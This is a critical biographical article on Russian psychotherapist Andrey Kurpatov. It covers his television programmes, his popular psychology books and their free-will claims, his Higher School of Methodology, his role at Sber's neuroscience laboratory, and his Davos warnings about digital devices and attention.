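# Andrey Kurpatov: psychotherapist, television presenter, author and scientific director of Sber's neuroscience laboratory

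## Medical training, clinical practice and television, as the press reported them

Andrey Kurpatov is a Russian psychotherapist from St Petersburg. He became widely known in 2005, when he began hosting a daily television programme in which he talked with members of the public about their problems. He has written dozens of popular psychology books, founded the Higher School of Methodology, a teaching organisation, and become scientific director of a neuroscience laboratory at Sber, Russia's largest bank.

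*Putting Russia on the Couch*, a Moscow Times profile from June 2006, describes Kurpatov's early career in detail. It appeared a few weeks after the second of his two programmes began. The newspaper interviewed him near the Ostankino television centre in Moscow and telephoned other specialists for their opinion of him, so the profile includes both his own version of events and some criticism of it.

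### Psychotherapy in Russia before 2005

The Moscow Times overstated the case when it explained Kurpatov's success against a background in which psychotherapy had been "virtually nonexistent during the Soviet era". Brokman (2018), in *The Healing Power of Words*, a doctoral thesis on Soviet psychotherapy between 1956 and 1985, describes a diverse field whose practitioners campaigned to make it a separate medical speciality and to spread it through the state health system. They kept to methods that had gone out of fashion in the West, such as hypnosis and suggestion, and gave them new theoretical foundations. Some taught patients autogenic training, a form of self-induced relaxation. Leningrad (now St Petersburg) had its own school of psychotherapy. These doctors explained their work in the language of physiology and accepted the placebo as a legitimate treatment. They also thought psychotherapy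 could help treat or prevent almost any illness.

According to *Psychotherapy training among psychiatrists in Russia* (Chumakov, Kolpakov and colleagues, 2025), the country's first department of psychotherapy opened in Moscow in 1966, at an institute for the further training of doctors, and departments in other cities followed. In 1985 the state recognised psychotherapy as a medical speciality and reserved the title of psychotherapist for physicians.

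Soviet life largely lacked everyday therapeutic conversation, in which people discuss self-esteem or a failing marriage in psychological terms. Lerner (2011), in *TV Therapy Without Psychology*, notes that psychoanalysis was met with enthusiasm in Russia at the start of the twentieth century but never shaped how people there understood themselves or their relationships. Lerner argues that therapeutic talk took hold after the Soviet period through television, self-help books and coaching, "before or without psychology", meaning without a base of psychological knowledge. Soviet patients could receive psychotherapy from a doctor in a clinic, but a television audience in 2005 was still likely to find Kurpatov's kind of conversation unfamiliar.

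Viewers had seen a psychotherapist on television before Kurpatov. In 1989 Anatoly Kashpirovsky, who presented himself as a hypnotist and psychic healer, attempted mass hypnosis in a series of Soviet broadcasts. According to a Moscow Times column on Kashpirovsky, a pop singer later told him that watching the show had made a pain in his knee disappear. Kurpatov's programme was much more modest, with a doctor asking one guest about one problem.

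### Training and clinic

Kurpatov comes from a family of army doctors. He studied at St Petersburg's Academy of Postgraduate Medical Studies, where his father headed the psychotherapy department in 2006. His first medical degree and any clinical posts he held before he had his own clinic are unconfirmed.

The rules of the profession give some idea of the training behind Kurpatov's title. According to Chumakov and colleagues, for several decades a future psychotherapist in Russia completed six years of general medical education, postgraduate training in psychiatry (usually two years), a four-month course at a state institution and a certification examination. In 2003 new legislation also admitted physicians who had no psychiatric training. Psychologists could, and still can, learn psychotherapeutic methods on public or private courses, but they cannot obtain official certification as psychotherapists.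 Journalists have continued to describe Kurpatov in medical terms. Zaitseva (2026), in the *Argumenty i Fakty* article *Опыт, который лечит. Почему специалисты все чаще выбирают психологию*, calls him a "врач-психотерапевт", or physician-psychotherapist. A newspaper's label does not prove that he has a medical degree, but the label and his place at a postgraduate medical school both point to one.

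Kurpatov favoured behavioural psychotherapy, which works by changing habits of action and reaction. Like his father, he thought it should include medical treatment. He told The Moscow Times in 2006 that Russians needed good advice but also "simple help with their mental state". He said the previous 15 years, which began with the breakup of the Soviet Union, had badly undermined it. Psychotherapy in Russia should therefore be medical, he argued, "at least at the present stage". This qualification ties his argument to conditions at the time and leaves open what psychotherapy should be in a calmer period. He gave no figures for the decline in mental health and did not compare patients who received medicines with patients who did not.

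His view fit the Soviet tradition of treating psychotherapy as a branch of medicine, and a system that certified only doctors. But he criticized ordinary medical practice and wanted medicine to include explanation. He complained that a general practitioner never tells a patient why he has high blood pressure, and instead prescribes pills and shows him the door.

Few Russians could easily get psychotherapy. Kurpatov said that polyclinics, the outpatient centres where most people see a doctor, did not generally offer it for free, and that psychotherapists worked in specialised psychiatric clinics. Most cities had emergency telephone lines that referred callers to psychotherapists for free consultations. A television programme was much easier to access for someone who had insomnia but did not want to go to a psychiatric clinic.

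Kurpatov had a private clinic in St Petersburg, but by June 2006 he was not practising, and doctors he had trained staffed it. He was working as a presenter and author when he became the best-known psychotherapist on daytime television. The profile does not cover how many patients the clinic saw or how they fared, so it cannot serve as evidence for his methods.

### The two programmes

Kurpatov said he worked on the first programme for three years before it aired. "There are No Problems With Doctor Kurpatov" started in May 2005 on Domashny, a newly launched channel that about half of the Russian population could receive. The channel showed it every afternoon and evening. The Moscow Times printed no ratings, but the number of people who watched was presumably far smaller than the number who could receive the channel.

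The crew filmed the 42-minute episodes in an apartment. A member of the public, usually a woman, sat with Kurpatov in a softly lit room and raised a long-standing but not very serious problem, such as insomnia, fear of blood, low self-esteem or difficulty making relationships last. They discussed it, and at the end the guest explained to viewers how Kurpatov had helped her to move on.

That closing statement made each episode look like a successful treatment, with a complaint at the start and relief at the end. But it came too early to be strong evidence that the treatment had worked, since a woman who has slept badly for years, for example, cannot know by the end of one conversation whether she will now sleep well.

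The Domashny programme ended in January 2006, the month Kurpatov appeared on the cover of the celebrity magazine *Hello!*. On 29 May Channel One, a national broadcaster, relaunched it as "Doctor Kurpatov", at 4.20 p.m. on weekdays. The new budget paid for a set at Ostankino with leather armchairs and a screen showing Michelangelo's "Creation of Adam". When he gave his interview, Kurpatov was about to film a block of 20 episodes, enough for four weeks.

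The move gave him a national audience on weekday afternoons. He called it "a chance to talk to every single person", but admitted that the daytime slot bothered him and hinted that he would like an evening one. A few hours earlier each day, Channel One showed "Malakhov +", whose host, Gennady Malakhov, promoted folk medicine and had written a book on preventing and treating cancer by traditional methods. Kurpatov described his own programme as an "alternative" to Malakhov's solutions, but he was careful not to attack a colleague on the same channel. He credited Malakhov with explaining illnesses to people, which in his opinion ordinary doctors failed to do.

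Both men were part of a larger change in Russian broadcasting. In *Moscow's Echo*, Matza (2009) examined a new wave of self-help talk shows, many on state-run media, through the radio programme "For Adults about Adults", which gave callers psychological advice. Matza argued that the programme encouraged people to see themselves as autonomous and responsible for their own lives. In *Adapting the Therapeutic Discourse to Post-Soviet Media Culture*, a study of a makeover programme, Lerner and Zbenovich (2013) mention "Doctor Kurpatov" in a note as an example of a "professional show", which they distinguish from the psychological documentary dramas on the same channel. The label fits, because Kurpatov appeared under the title of doctor and drew his authority on screen from his profession. That is why other members of the profession took an interest in how he used that authority.

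### Objections from other specialists

Viktoria Potapova, president of the Moscow Society of Psychoanalysts, told The Moscow Times that her colleagues were glad of the public's growing interest in psychology, but she disliked Kurpatov's programme. She saw it as a symptom of a consumer society that wants quick and easy solutions. Her main objection was that "you can't fully understand a person in the course of an hour." She remembered a guest who repeatedly told Kurpatov, "You're not listening to me."

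Potapova had watched only snippets of the programme, after hearing about it from her patients, and one frustrated guest is weak evidence about a daily series. She also spoke as a psychoanalyst. Psychoanalysis seeks the roots of a person's troubles over many sessions, and any 42-minute conversation will fail by that standard. A behavioural psychotherapist could fairly answer that a therapist can help a woman with a fear of blood without fully understanding her. But changing a habit takes practice, and someone has to check whether the new habit lasts, which the programme could not do without a second session. Kurpatov's own approach therefore gives as good a reason as Potapova's to doubt that a single conversation is enough. His insistence that psychotherapy in Russia should be medical makes the televised version seem even less adequate.

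Valery Krasnov, who headed the psychiatric research institute of the Russian Academy of Medical Sciences, barely watched television and had not seen the programme. He said he had heard "many critical comments" in his circle, but this is hearsay about psychiatrists' opinions and includes no criticism that could be examined.

Kurpatov first responded by dividing his profession into people who understand what is important and people who do not, and he put his critics in the second group. This is not an argument, because it could be used to dismiss any criticism. He added that "huge numbers of specialists" recognised the need to begin talking about psychological problems. He may well have been right, and Potapova herself welcomed the public interest, but a specialist can want more public discussion of psychology and still think the programme is a poor way to promote it.

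His better defence was that the sessions "are not psychotherapy". He did not consult with guests after the programme, and he said his task was to popularise psychotherapy by explaining what it is and why a person might seek it. If so, Potapova's objection is much weaker, because a doctor showing the public what such a conversation looks like does not need to understand his guest completely.

But Kurpatov also called the television sessions "highly effective", reasoning that a person who has decided to solve a problem in front of so many viewers is strongly motivated to change. This explanation concerns only the guests. If the purpose was to popularise psychotherapy, the relevant effect would be on viewers, some of whom might have gone on to consult a psychotherapist. If the sessions changed the guests, they were a form of treatment, which again raises the question of whether one conversation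 is enough.

On a charitable reading, Kurpatov may have used "psychotherapy" in the strict medical sense of a course of treatment under a doctor, and regarded the televised session as only a helpful talk. Brokman finds a similarly blurred boundary between therapy, prevention and plain conversation in Soviet psychotherapeutic theory, so the idea would not have been strange to a doctor trained in St Petersburg. This reading removes the contradiction, but Kurpatov still gave no results to support the claim "highly effective".

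His explanation is not very convincing. People who volunteer to discuss their problems on national television are probably more determined than most, so some of them might have improved without Kurpatov. The audience that strengthened a guest's resolve also gave her a reason to declare success before the episode ended. Kashpirovsky's singer was also sure about his knee, so a guest's confidence doesn't show that the treatment worked. A newspaper interview is good evidence of what Kurpatov said and how his programme worked, but somebody would have had to ask the guests again some months later to learn whether they got better.

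### The format lawsuit and the end of the first programme

The first programme ended in January 2006 amid a legal dispute. Ramil Garifullin, a psychologist from Kazan, sued, claiming that he had invented its format and that Andrei Razbash, its producer for a time, had stolen it. Many press reports at the time connected the closure with the lawsuit.

Kurpatov rejected the accusation. "I don't have a format -- the format is me," he told The Moscow Times. He said that Razbash had worked with him for only three months of the three years he had spent preparing the programme, and that Garifullin withdrew the suit once Domashny stopped showing it. He attributed the closure to exhaustion, saying that the four people making the daily programme could not physically go on.

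Both explanations could be true. A team of four with an episode to deliver every day had good reason to stop, and a lawsuit would hardly have encouraged them to continue. The withdrawal of the suit doesn't show who was right, because the plaintiff may have got what he wanted when the programme left the air, or may no longer have seen any point in going to court. Kurpatov's figure of three months is relevant to how much Razbash could have contributed, but Razbash could still have brought the idea with him. Kurpatov's remark that he himself was the format describes well why people watched, but it doesn't address who first thought of seating a psychologist and a guest in a quiet room and ending with the guest's testimony. That arrangement may have been borrowed, since Lerner observes that Russian television of the period copied ready-made Western formats for its therapeutic programmes, apparently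 without changes.

Kurpatov first appeared on Channel One less than five months after his Domashny programme ended. He hosted a new programme with a similar purpose and a larger staff and budget.

Two decades later, in July 2026, Zaitseva consulted him for a newspaper article on why people who have worked for some years in other fields retrain as psychologists, and which of their old skills prove useful. According to the article, interest in psychological education was growing. Under Russian rules, these career-changers could call themselves psychologists after retraining, but without a medical degree they could not become psychotherapists like Kurpatov.

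## Popular psychology books and the Higher School of Methodology

By June 2006, a few weeks into his second television programme, Kurpatov had written about 30 books. Many Russian bookshops displayed them prominently in their psychology sections, with his face on the covers. According to The Moscow Times, a January 2006 article in the Russian edition of *Forbes*, headlined "The Happiness Trade", estimated that he had earned $1.8 million from writing self-help books. Kurpatov called it a "nasty little article" and talked at length about how much it had upset him, but The Moscow Times printed no earnings figure from him.

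No text by Kurpatov for other psychotherapists has been confirmed. Anna Tyurkina, a student at Tomsk State University, examined the language of three of his books in *Сквозные метафорические модели в психотерапевтическом дискурсе* (Recurring metaphorical models in psychotherapeutic discourse), a student conference abstract. She describes him as an author of both scientific and popular science works, but all three books are popular and she names no others. A manual for clinicians would help readers judge his methods because it should specify which patients a treatment suits and how often it fails, details that readers don't expect from a pocket guide.

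### The pocket guides

The early books covered everyday troubles, from depression to poor sleep. Kurpatov told The Moscow Times that he planned to write about every problem he considered important and thought he was two-thirds done. He had about 30 titles at the time, which would put the full plan at about 45.

*How Can You Survive Divorce?*, published in 2006, shows how these guides worked. A woman from a provincial city told Kurpatov at a party that it was his most popular book, though this anecdote says little about sales. He wrote it only for women because, he explained, men usually initiate divorce. He offered no figures for this claim, and it is doubtful, since Soviet women filed for divorce more often than men did. The spouse who files is not always the one who ended the marriage, so Kurpatov may have been thinking of husbands who leave. Even then, a man whose wife has left him could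 use the same help.

The book quotes women speaking in group-therapy sessions. A reader whose husband has just left can recognize her own thoughts in another woman's words, and this may comfort her more than a doctor's explanation would. The quotations are no stronger as evidence than the closing statements of his television guests, and Kurpatov also chose which women to quote.

He also repeatedly referred readers to his other works. One footnote recommends *Beauty and the Beast* for the difference between male and female psychology and *The Secrets of Adam and Eve* for the difference in sexuality. These references kept each volume small enough for a pocket and advertised his other books.

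### From marriage to the brain

Kurpatov later wrote much more about the brain but kept his old subjects. The editions Tyurkina studied give a rough chronology. *Man and Woman* (2013) deals with relations between the sexes, *The Red Pill* (2017) uses scientific experiments to explain how the brain works, and *The Main Questions of Life* (2019) returns to advice on how to fulfil oneself in different areas of life. The advice books contained some biology even before *The Red Pill*. Tyurkina cites a passage from *Man and Woman* about rain washing minerals out of rocks to make the "primordial soup" in which life began.

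In another book, *Чертоги разума. Убей в себе идиота* (Halls of the Mind: Kill the Idiot in Yourself), he wrote about thinking itself, including why people find it hard to concentrate for long and why simplifying everything is a bad idea. Unlike his guide for people getting over a divorce, the later books are meant for everyone, which gives him a larger market but also means making a more ambitious claim to expertise.

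### "The Red Pill"

The title, *Красная таблетка* in Russian, recalls the film *The Matrix*, whose hero swallows a red pill and discovers that his world is an illusion. The subtitle is an instruction to look the truth in the eye. Early in the book, Kurpatov promises that readers who wince and swallow the pill will understand that the world around them is a "theatre of shadows".

An anonymous reader's summary on the website of the Russian bank T-Bank, *#178 "Красная таблетка"*, sets out the argument that follows. It is a retelling and may be cruder than the original. In outline, it runs as follows:

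1. The brain makes a person's decisions. The conscious thought that something must be done comes a few seconds later, and the person sincerely takes it for the origin of the decision.
2. Nobody has a single personality. People behave differently with friends, at work and in the family, and the brain selects which "personality" to switch on.
3. A human being is therefore a puppet of the brain, and can do almost nothing about it. Consciousness is a toy that evolution produced for our reassurance.
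4. The brain deserves less admiration than it gets. People take their languages, and nearly all their thoughts, from nature and culture.
5. Genius comes from about 10,000 hours of practice in one narrow field.
6. Living things are built to survive, so happiness comes only in brief moments during the struggle. Life is about development and overcoming difficulties.

The summary attributes the first step to "numerous" studies without naming them. The best-known experiment of this kind was published in 1983 by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues. Participants moved a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary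 movement. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants placed the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. On these figures, the brain began preparing to act about a third of a second before the person was aware of intending to move.

A delay of several seconds better fits a later experiment, from 2008, in which Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose freely between a left and a right button. Patterns of brain activity could predict the choice seven seconds or more before the person was aware of having made it, but the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that earlier brain activity biases the choice, but not that the choice has already been made by the time the person becomes aware of it.

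Libet's timings can also be interpreted differently. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity that lead to a movement when they happen to cross a threshold. When researchers average recordings backwards from the moment of movement, these fluctuations look like a steady build-up, even though no decision was made at its start. Uri Maoz and colleagues then compared arbitrary choices with choices that mattered, asking participants which of two charities should receive a real donation. They found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones, which are much more like deciding whether to leave a marriage.

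Scholars in Russia disagree about what follows from such findings. Klucharev, who directs a neuroscience institute at HSE University in Moscow, takes a position close to Kurpatov's in *Deep Disillusionment*. He argues that free will as people commonly think of it does not exist, because the brain often decides before they are aware of the choice. He thinks this makes people's actions easy to predict from their past behaviour. But predictability is a weak argument against free will, since a friend who always orders the same soup is easy to predict and still chooses it.

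Sekatskaya (2020), in *Философская значимость исследований свободы воли в нейронауке* (The philosophical significance of neuroscientific research on free will), examines the arguments by which Libet moved from his measurements to the conclusion that conscious initiation is impossible. Libet himself held that consciousness can still cancel a movement in the last fraction of a second, which alone would make "puppet" too strong a word. Kuznetsov (2023), in *Химера натурализма и свобода воли* (The chimera of naturalism and free will), objects to scientific arguments against free will in general, arguing that they depend on a concept of free will that natural science could not investigate.

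Kuznetsov does not discuss Kurpatov, but his objection applies to the third step. A puppet needs a puppeteer, so the comparison works only if the person and the brain are separate. But the summary also includes the conclusion that "we are our brain". If that is true, a decision made by my brain is a decision made by me, and the experiments show only that I become aware of some of my decisions late, which takes away much less control than the puppet comparison implies.

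The second step is also weaker than it looks. The summary supports it by citing the American psychologist William James, who wrote that a man has as many social selves as there are people who recognise him. James was describing one part of the self among several and did not conclude that there was no personality. People do behave differently at work and at home, but psychologists who average behaviour over many situations find stable differences between people. For example, someone who is more talkative than her colleagues in the office is often also more talkative than her relatives at dinner.

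For the fifth step Kurpatov relies on a 1993 study by Anders Ericsson and two colleagues, who asked violinists at a West Berlin music academy to estimate how much they had practised since childhood. According to the summary, future soloists had accumulated 10,000 hours, promising musicians 8,000 and future schoolteachers about 4,000. These are the rounded figures of popular retellings. In the original study the three groups averaged about 7,400, 5,300 and 3,400 hours by the age of 18, and the best group reached 10,000 at around 20. That figure was an average at one age, not a threshold for genius. When Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study in 2019, the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, though both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished.

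The step from these findings to advice is the hardest to defend. If people can do almost nothing about what their brains decide, it is hard to see why anyone should tell them to practise for 10,000 hours or to embrace difficulty. Kurpatov could reasonably reply that books also act on the brain, and that a reader who learns that she overrates her own control may arrange her life differently, for example by building habits instead of relying on willpower. That reply would suit a behavioural psychotherapist, but he would have to give up the claim that people can do "almost nothing". He would also need evidence that the advice changes what readers do, which experiments on button-pressing cannot provide. Biology alone cannot establish the sixth step either. Evolution shaped living things to survive, but it does not follow that people should prefer struggle to comfort.

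The bookseller Karusel Books advertises the sequel, *Red pill 2. The whole truth about success*, as a 352-page account of success "based only on scientific facts". It promises that buyers will learn to concentrate, overcome obstacles and "get rid of the fear of failure forever", though no finding in neuroscience could justify the word "forever". This promise of self-improvement may not be the author's, but it seems at odds with the first volume's portrayal of a person as a puppet.

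### Metaphors and readers

These books owe part of their appeal to their language. Tyurkina found more than 200 figurative words and expressions in each of the three she studied, and grouped them by the area of life they came from. The most common sources were food, animals and the elements of water, air and fire. Kurpatov writes that people "chew" information without tasting its meaning and "swallow" an uncomfortable truth along with the red pill. He calls young people who marry too early "скороспелые", a word for crops that ripen fast. Tyurkina suggests that he favours these sources because food is a basic need and the elements make up the human environment.

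Her explanation is plausible, but ordinary Russian is full of food metaphors too, and she did not compare Kurpatov with other writers. She also treats the reader as the psychotherapist's remote client, although a reader, unlike a client, cannot tell him that he has misunderstood. She says metaphors strongly affect such a client by engaging the imagination and making difficult concepts familiar, but she analysed only the texts, so the effect on readers is an assumption.

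Interviews suggest that readers are more resistant than Tyurkina's account allows. Mikhaylova and Khalilulina (2026), in *Reading Agency in the Therapeutic Market*, spoke to 15 adult readers of self-help books in Russia, all volunteers from online psychological communities. These readers weighed authors' credibility, read selectively and argued with prescriptive advice. They also complained of a saturated market and of books that did not fit their culture. As a Russian doctor writing for Russians, Kurpatov has an advantage on that last point, though the study is not about him and its volunteers were probably more critical than the average buyer.

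The size of his readership is hard to estimate. *The Red Pill* had 1,749 ratings and 150 reviews on Goodreads, which is respectable for a book in Russian on a mainly English-language site, but the people who rated it must be a small fraction of his readers. They rated it by whether they liked it, and hardly any of them could know whether it had improved their decisions.

### The Higher School of Methodology and "Mind Games"

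Kurpatov founded the Higher School of Methodology and is its president. He also founded "Mind Games" (Игры разума), a centre in St Petersburg known as an "intellectual cluster". He is the only confirmed link between the two. It is unconfirmed whether the school holds classes at the centre or shares staff with it, or what year he founded the school.

"Methodology" usually means the study of methods, especially those of science. In Russia the word is also associated with the philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky, whose Moscow Methodological Circle began in the 1950s. Its members treated methodology as a separate discipline concerned with how people think and organise their work, and later taught it through long group games in which participants tackled practical problems. No debt to this tradition is confirmed in Kurpatov's case, though his interest in thinking as a skill and the name "Mind Games"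 might suggest one. The school's own definition of methodology, its curriculum, its intended students and the form of its courses are also unconfirmed, so his books on the brain and on thinking allow at best a guess at what it teaches.

The school's name could mislead prospective students about its status. In Russian, "высшая школа" (higher school) can refer to higher education as a whole, and the Higher School of Economics, where Klucharev works, is a full university. But private organisations that are not universities can also use similar words. Under Russian law, an institution needs state accreditation for a programme before it can award state-recognised degrees in it, and Kurpatov's school has no confirmed accreditation of this kind. A certificate of attendance may be useful, but it would not qualify its holder for a post that requires a degree.

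No independent assessment of the school's results is confirmed either. Researchers could conduct one by testing students' reasoning before and after a course and comparing their results with those of similar people who had not yet enrolled. The test would need to use problems the course had not covered, because people who train on a mental exercise reliably get better at it but often improve little at anything else.

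## Sber's neuroscience laboratory and his warnings about digital technology

Kurpatov was president of the Higher School of Methodology when Sberbank, as Sber then called itself, chose him to guide research at a new Neuroscience and Human Behaviour Laboratory. The Armenian banking site Banks.am reported the news on 12 February 2019 in *Sberbank to create an emotional bond with users of its ecosystem*. In the bank's press release, which appears in Finextra's *Sberbank to create human science and behaviour laboratory*, Lev Khasis, first deputy chairman of the executive board, welcomed Kurpatov "to the Sberbank team", so he probably joined at about that time.

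The bank planned branches of the laboratory in St Petersburg and Moscow but did not say when work would begin, according to East-West Digital News' *Sberbank announces neuroscience laboratory to “connect emotionally” with customers*. By January 2020 Kurpatov was appearing in public as the laboratory's scientific director.

### The post

English-language sources give his title as "Scientific Director" (the press release), "Research supervisor" (Banks.am) and "Chief Research Officer" (Sber's own web page, *Neuroscience and human behavior Lab*). All three probably translate the Russian "научный руководитель", which means the person who guides a laboratory's research. The term can also mean a thesis supervisor, which may explain the Banks.am version. A scientific director need not manage the staff or the budget, and it is unconfirmed who manages them at Sber.

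Sber's page still listed him in June 2026. *Argumenty i Fakty* listed Sberbank next to his name in the keywords for Zaitseva's article, published at the end of July, but this is only weak evidence that he was still there. Whether he has kept the post since then is unconfirmed.

The bank introduced Kurpatov as a "renowned scientist" and said he had written more than a hundred scientific papers (Banks.am wrote "studies"), but it didn't name any. The Russian original was probably "научных работ", which can include conference abstracts and teaching materials, so the number is a poor measure of his research. Khasis also praised his experience of "managing complex media projects". That was a sensible reason to hire him, because the laboratory's main task was to improve how the bank communicates with its customers.

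### What the laboratory does

Khasis wanted to use the laboratory's work to form an "emotional connection" with everyone who used the bank's products, and called this connection "the basis of our competitiveness". By then Sberbank's products also included those of its online shopping, health and food companies.

Sber divides the laboratory into three centres. The research centre carries out studies that business units order, along with some basic research. The data centre looks for behavioural traits in customer data, and the consulting centre advises on products, communications and internal processes.

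The laboratory could help a business unit find out why customers abandon a loan application halfway through. Volunteers would fill in the form while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and for how long. Electrodes on the scalp would record the brain's electrical activity to within thousandths of a second, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). A GSR meter would measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat from excitement or stress. If the volunteers stared at a line about fees and their skin conductance jumped, the bank should probably start by rewriting that line. The laboratory also has access to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can show where in the brain activity changes, and a transcranial stimulator, which alters brain activity from outside the skull.

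These instruments cannot read thoughts, and researchers who use them to infer emotions can easily be wrong, because skin conductance rises with both pleasure and annoyance and a single brain region takes part in many tasks. The bank could answer the commercial question more directly by showing half its customers the new form and counting how many finish it.

The bank's press service told East-West Digital News that it knew of no similar laboratory at any financial institution, but the methods were already familiar in business. In 2011, the American market research company Nielsen bought NeuroFocus, a firm that used EEG to test advertisements.

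The data centre's work could affect customers more seriously. Sber uses behavioural traits to personalise its messages and to "enrich" its recommendation and scoring systems, though it is unconfirmed which scoring systems use them. In banking, scoring usually means estimating how likely a borrower is to repay. If Sber uses the traits for that purpose, they could influence whether a customer gets a loan, and a mistake would harm her far more than a badly worded advertisement would.

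SberQ is a platform for assessing current and potential senior managers. Its tasks, scoring method and weight in promotion decisions are unconfirmed. The usual way to test such a tool is to assess a group of managers, withhold the scores from their superiors, and compare the scores with the managers' performance a year or two later. No published test of this kind is confirmed for SberQ. In a 2022 review of selection methods, Paul Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had the highest average correlation with job performance, about 0.42. To be worth using, SberQ would need to predict performance better than a good interview does, or improve the prediction when combined with one.

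### Centrists, constructors and reflectors

The research centre bases its recommendations on what Sber calls three basic types of human behaviour: centrist, constructor and reflector. Sber's page does not define them, and no published definition or validation is confirmed. Their meanings are hard to infer from the names, since a "reflector" could be someone who thinks things over or someone who mirrors other people.

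The press service came closest to an explanation in 2019, when East-West Digital News asked for examples. It said that some people prefer to learn about a product in a group, while others need "a clear algorithm" and want to see the benefits. The bank hoped to recognise a customer's "type of thinking" as soon as the customer arrived. The press service did not use the three names, though the customer who needs an algorithm may be the constructor.

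Applied to a savings account, this would mean inviting customers of the first kind to a group presentation and sending the second kind a numbered guide that shows how much interest they would earn. To check whether the sorting is useful, the bank could take equal numbers of both kinds and choose at random who receives the invitation and who receives the guide. These invented results would support the types:

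| Customers | Opened an account after the presentation | Opened an account after the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted as preferring a group | 5% | 3% |
| Sorted as wanting an algorithm | 3% | 5% |

Matching the message to the customer would persuade 5 per cent of people, compared with 4 per cent if everyone received the same one. But if the guide persuaded 5 per cent of both types, the bank could send it to everybody regardless of type. In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed "learning styles", the theory that pupils learn better when teaching fits their preferred style. They required the same pattern of results, with different types of pupil learning best from different methods, and found almost no sound evidence for the theory.

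Personality matching has a better record in advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported on Facebook campaigns that had reached more than three million people. Advertisements that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience brought up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or general ones. Dean Eckles and other critics objected that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The findings also concern well-studied traits that people have to varying degrees, so they are not evidence for Sber's division of people into three types.

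### The Davos speech

On 23 January 2020 Kurpatov spoke at "Personal Transformation in Digital Age", Sberbank's business breakfast during the World Economic Forum in Davos. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, moderated the event, and the other speakers included the Indian spiritual teacher Sadhguru, the Oxford professor Ngaire Woods and the investor Ray Dalio. They discussed how digital technology affects people's well-being and what business leaders and governments should do about it. The Tatarstan government's website, tatarstan.ru, reported the event because the republic's president attended.

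The official report leaves out what Kurpatov said. According to second-hand accounts, he argued that only one of the brain's large networks, the central executive network, stays active while people consume content. He said the parts responsible for thinking receive no energy and the brain goes into a kind of hibernation. In his reported view, people who are always online therefore think in stereotypes and stop developing. He reportedly advised listeners to keep their phones at a distance if they wanted to think well.

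He is also associated with the term "digital autism", which has reached parents in Nizhnevartovsk, a Siberian oil town. A leaflet for parents on a school website there, *Цифровой (информационный) аутизм и его последствия* (Digital, or informational, autism and its consequences), attributes to him the definition that people with this condition cannot maintain lasting psychological contact and take no interest in anyone else's inner world. The term is a poor choice because autism is a developmental condition that begins in early childhood, and many autistic people care a great deal about others.

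In his Davos speech, Kurpatov argued that heavy device use weakens attention and thinking. The argument could be extended to say that this weakening leads to dependence on artificial intelligence (AI). Kurpatov's book *The Fourth World War* (Четвёртая мировая война) and his statements on AI from 2025 and 2026 may make that connection, but their contents and dates are unconfirmed. Russian journalists have made a similar connection. In July 2026, Yulia Borta's *Argumenty i Fakty* article *Бот вместо мозга* (A Bot Instead of a Brain) moved from search engines that spare people the effort of remembering to AI that sometimes spares them the effort of thinking.

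### Do devices weaken attention?

The brain mechanism is the least convincing part of the speech, at least as others have retold it. By the network for thinking, Kurpatov apparently meant the default mode network, which is active when people daydream, remember or imagine. This network can stay active while people take in content. In a 2016 study, Erez Simony, Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned people listening to a story and found that activity in the network followed the plot, with similar patterns in different listeners. The brain also does not deprive one region of energy to supply another, because its total energy use changes by only a few per cent between rest and concentrated work. It would be easier to defend the simpler claim that someone who is always reading messages has less time to think.

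He reportedly also cited an Israeli study, probably the one that Aviad Hadar and colleagues published in 2017. They compared 16 heavy smartphone users with 35 people who had never used a smartphone, and found that the heavy users were more impulsive and hyperactive. Because impulsive people may simply be keener on smartphones, the researchers then gave phones to a random selection of the non-users for three months. This changed how the new users processed numbers and thought about other people, but the researchers found the difference in hyperactivity only in the first comparison.

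An experiment by Adrian Ward and colleagues, also from 2017, supports the advice about distance. Participants did better on tests of memory and reasoning when their phones were in another room than when the phones were on the desk. Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda repeated the experiment in 2022 and found no such difference. Leaving the phone in another room does no harm, but it probably won't help much.

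*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) is much broader, covering 565 empirical papers and another 22 on AI. About 35 per cent of the 565 dealt with attention. People who often switch between several media are more easily distracted and find it harder to concentrate for long, and the link with everyday lapses of attention is small but consistent. This supports Kurpatov's general concern, though such a small link falls far short of the hibernation he warns about.

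The review also shows how hard it is to establish a cause. About three quarters of the studies in the main group tested people only once, and self-reports were the most common form of measurement. Family income and surroundings often influence both how much people use technology and how well they think. Children who already have trouble concentrating may also turn to screens more. Because Žnidarič and colleagues deliberately looked for harm, their review cannot show whether technology does more harm than good.

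Some experiments come closer to showing cause, and they suggest that the damage is reversible. In a study published in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 smartphone users to block mobile internet for two weeks. Many did not keep the block on throughout, but participants' sustained attention still improved on average, by an amount the researchers compared to being ten years younger. If two weeks can bring such an improvement, much of the problem lies in current habits, which is encouraging for Kurpatov, a psychotherapist who favours changing them.

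### Digital dementia as a diagnosis

Dementia is a decline in several mental abilities that is severe enough to interfere with everyday independence. Neither the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, nor the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, lists "digital dementia". ICD-11 does list gaming disorder, so it can include problems with technology when the evidence is strong enough. Borta's article nevertheless calls digital dementia a "diagnosis". It is unconfirmed whether Kurpatov does too.

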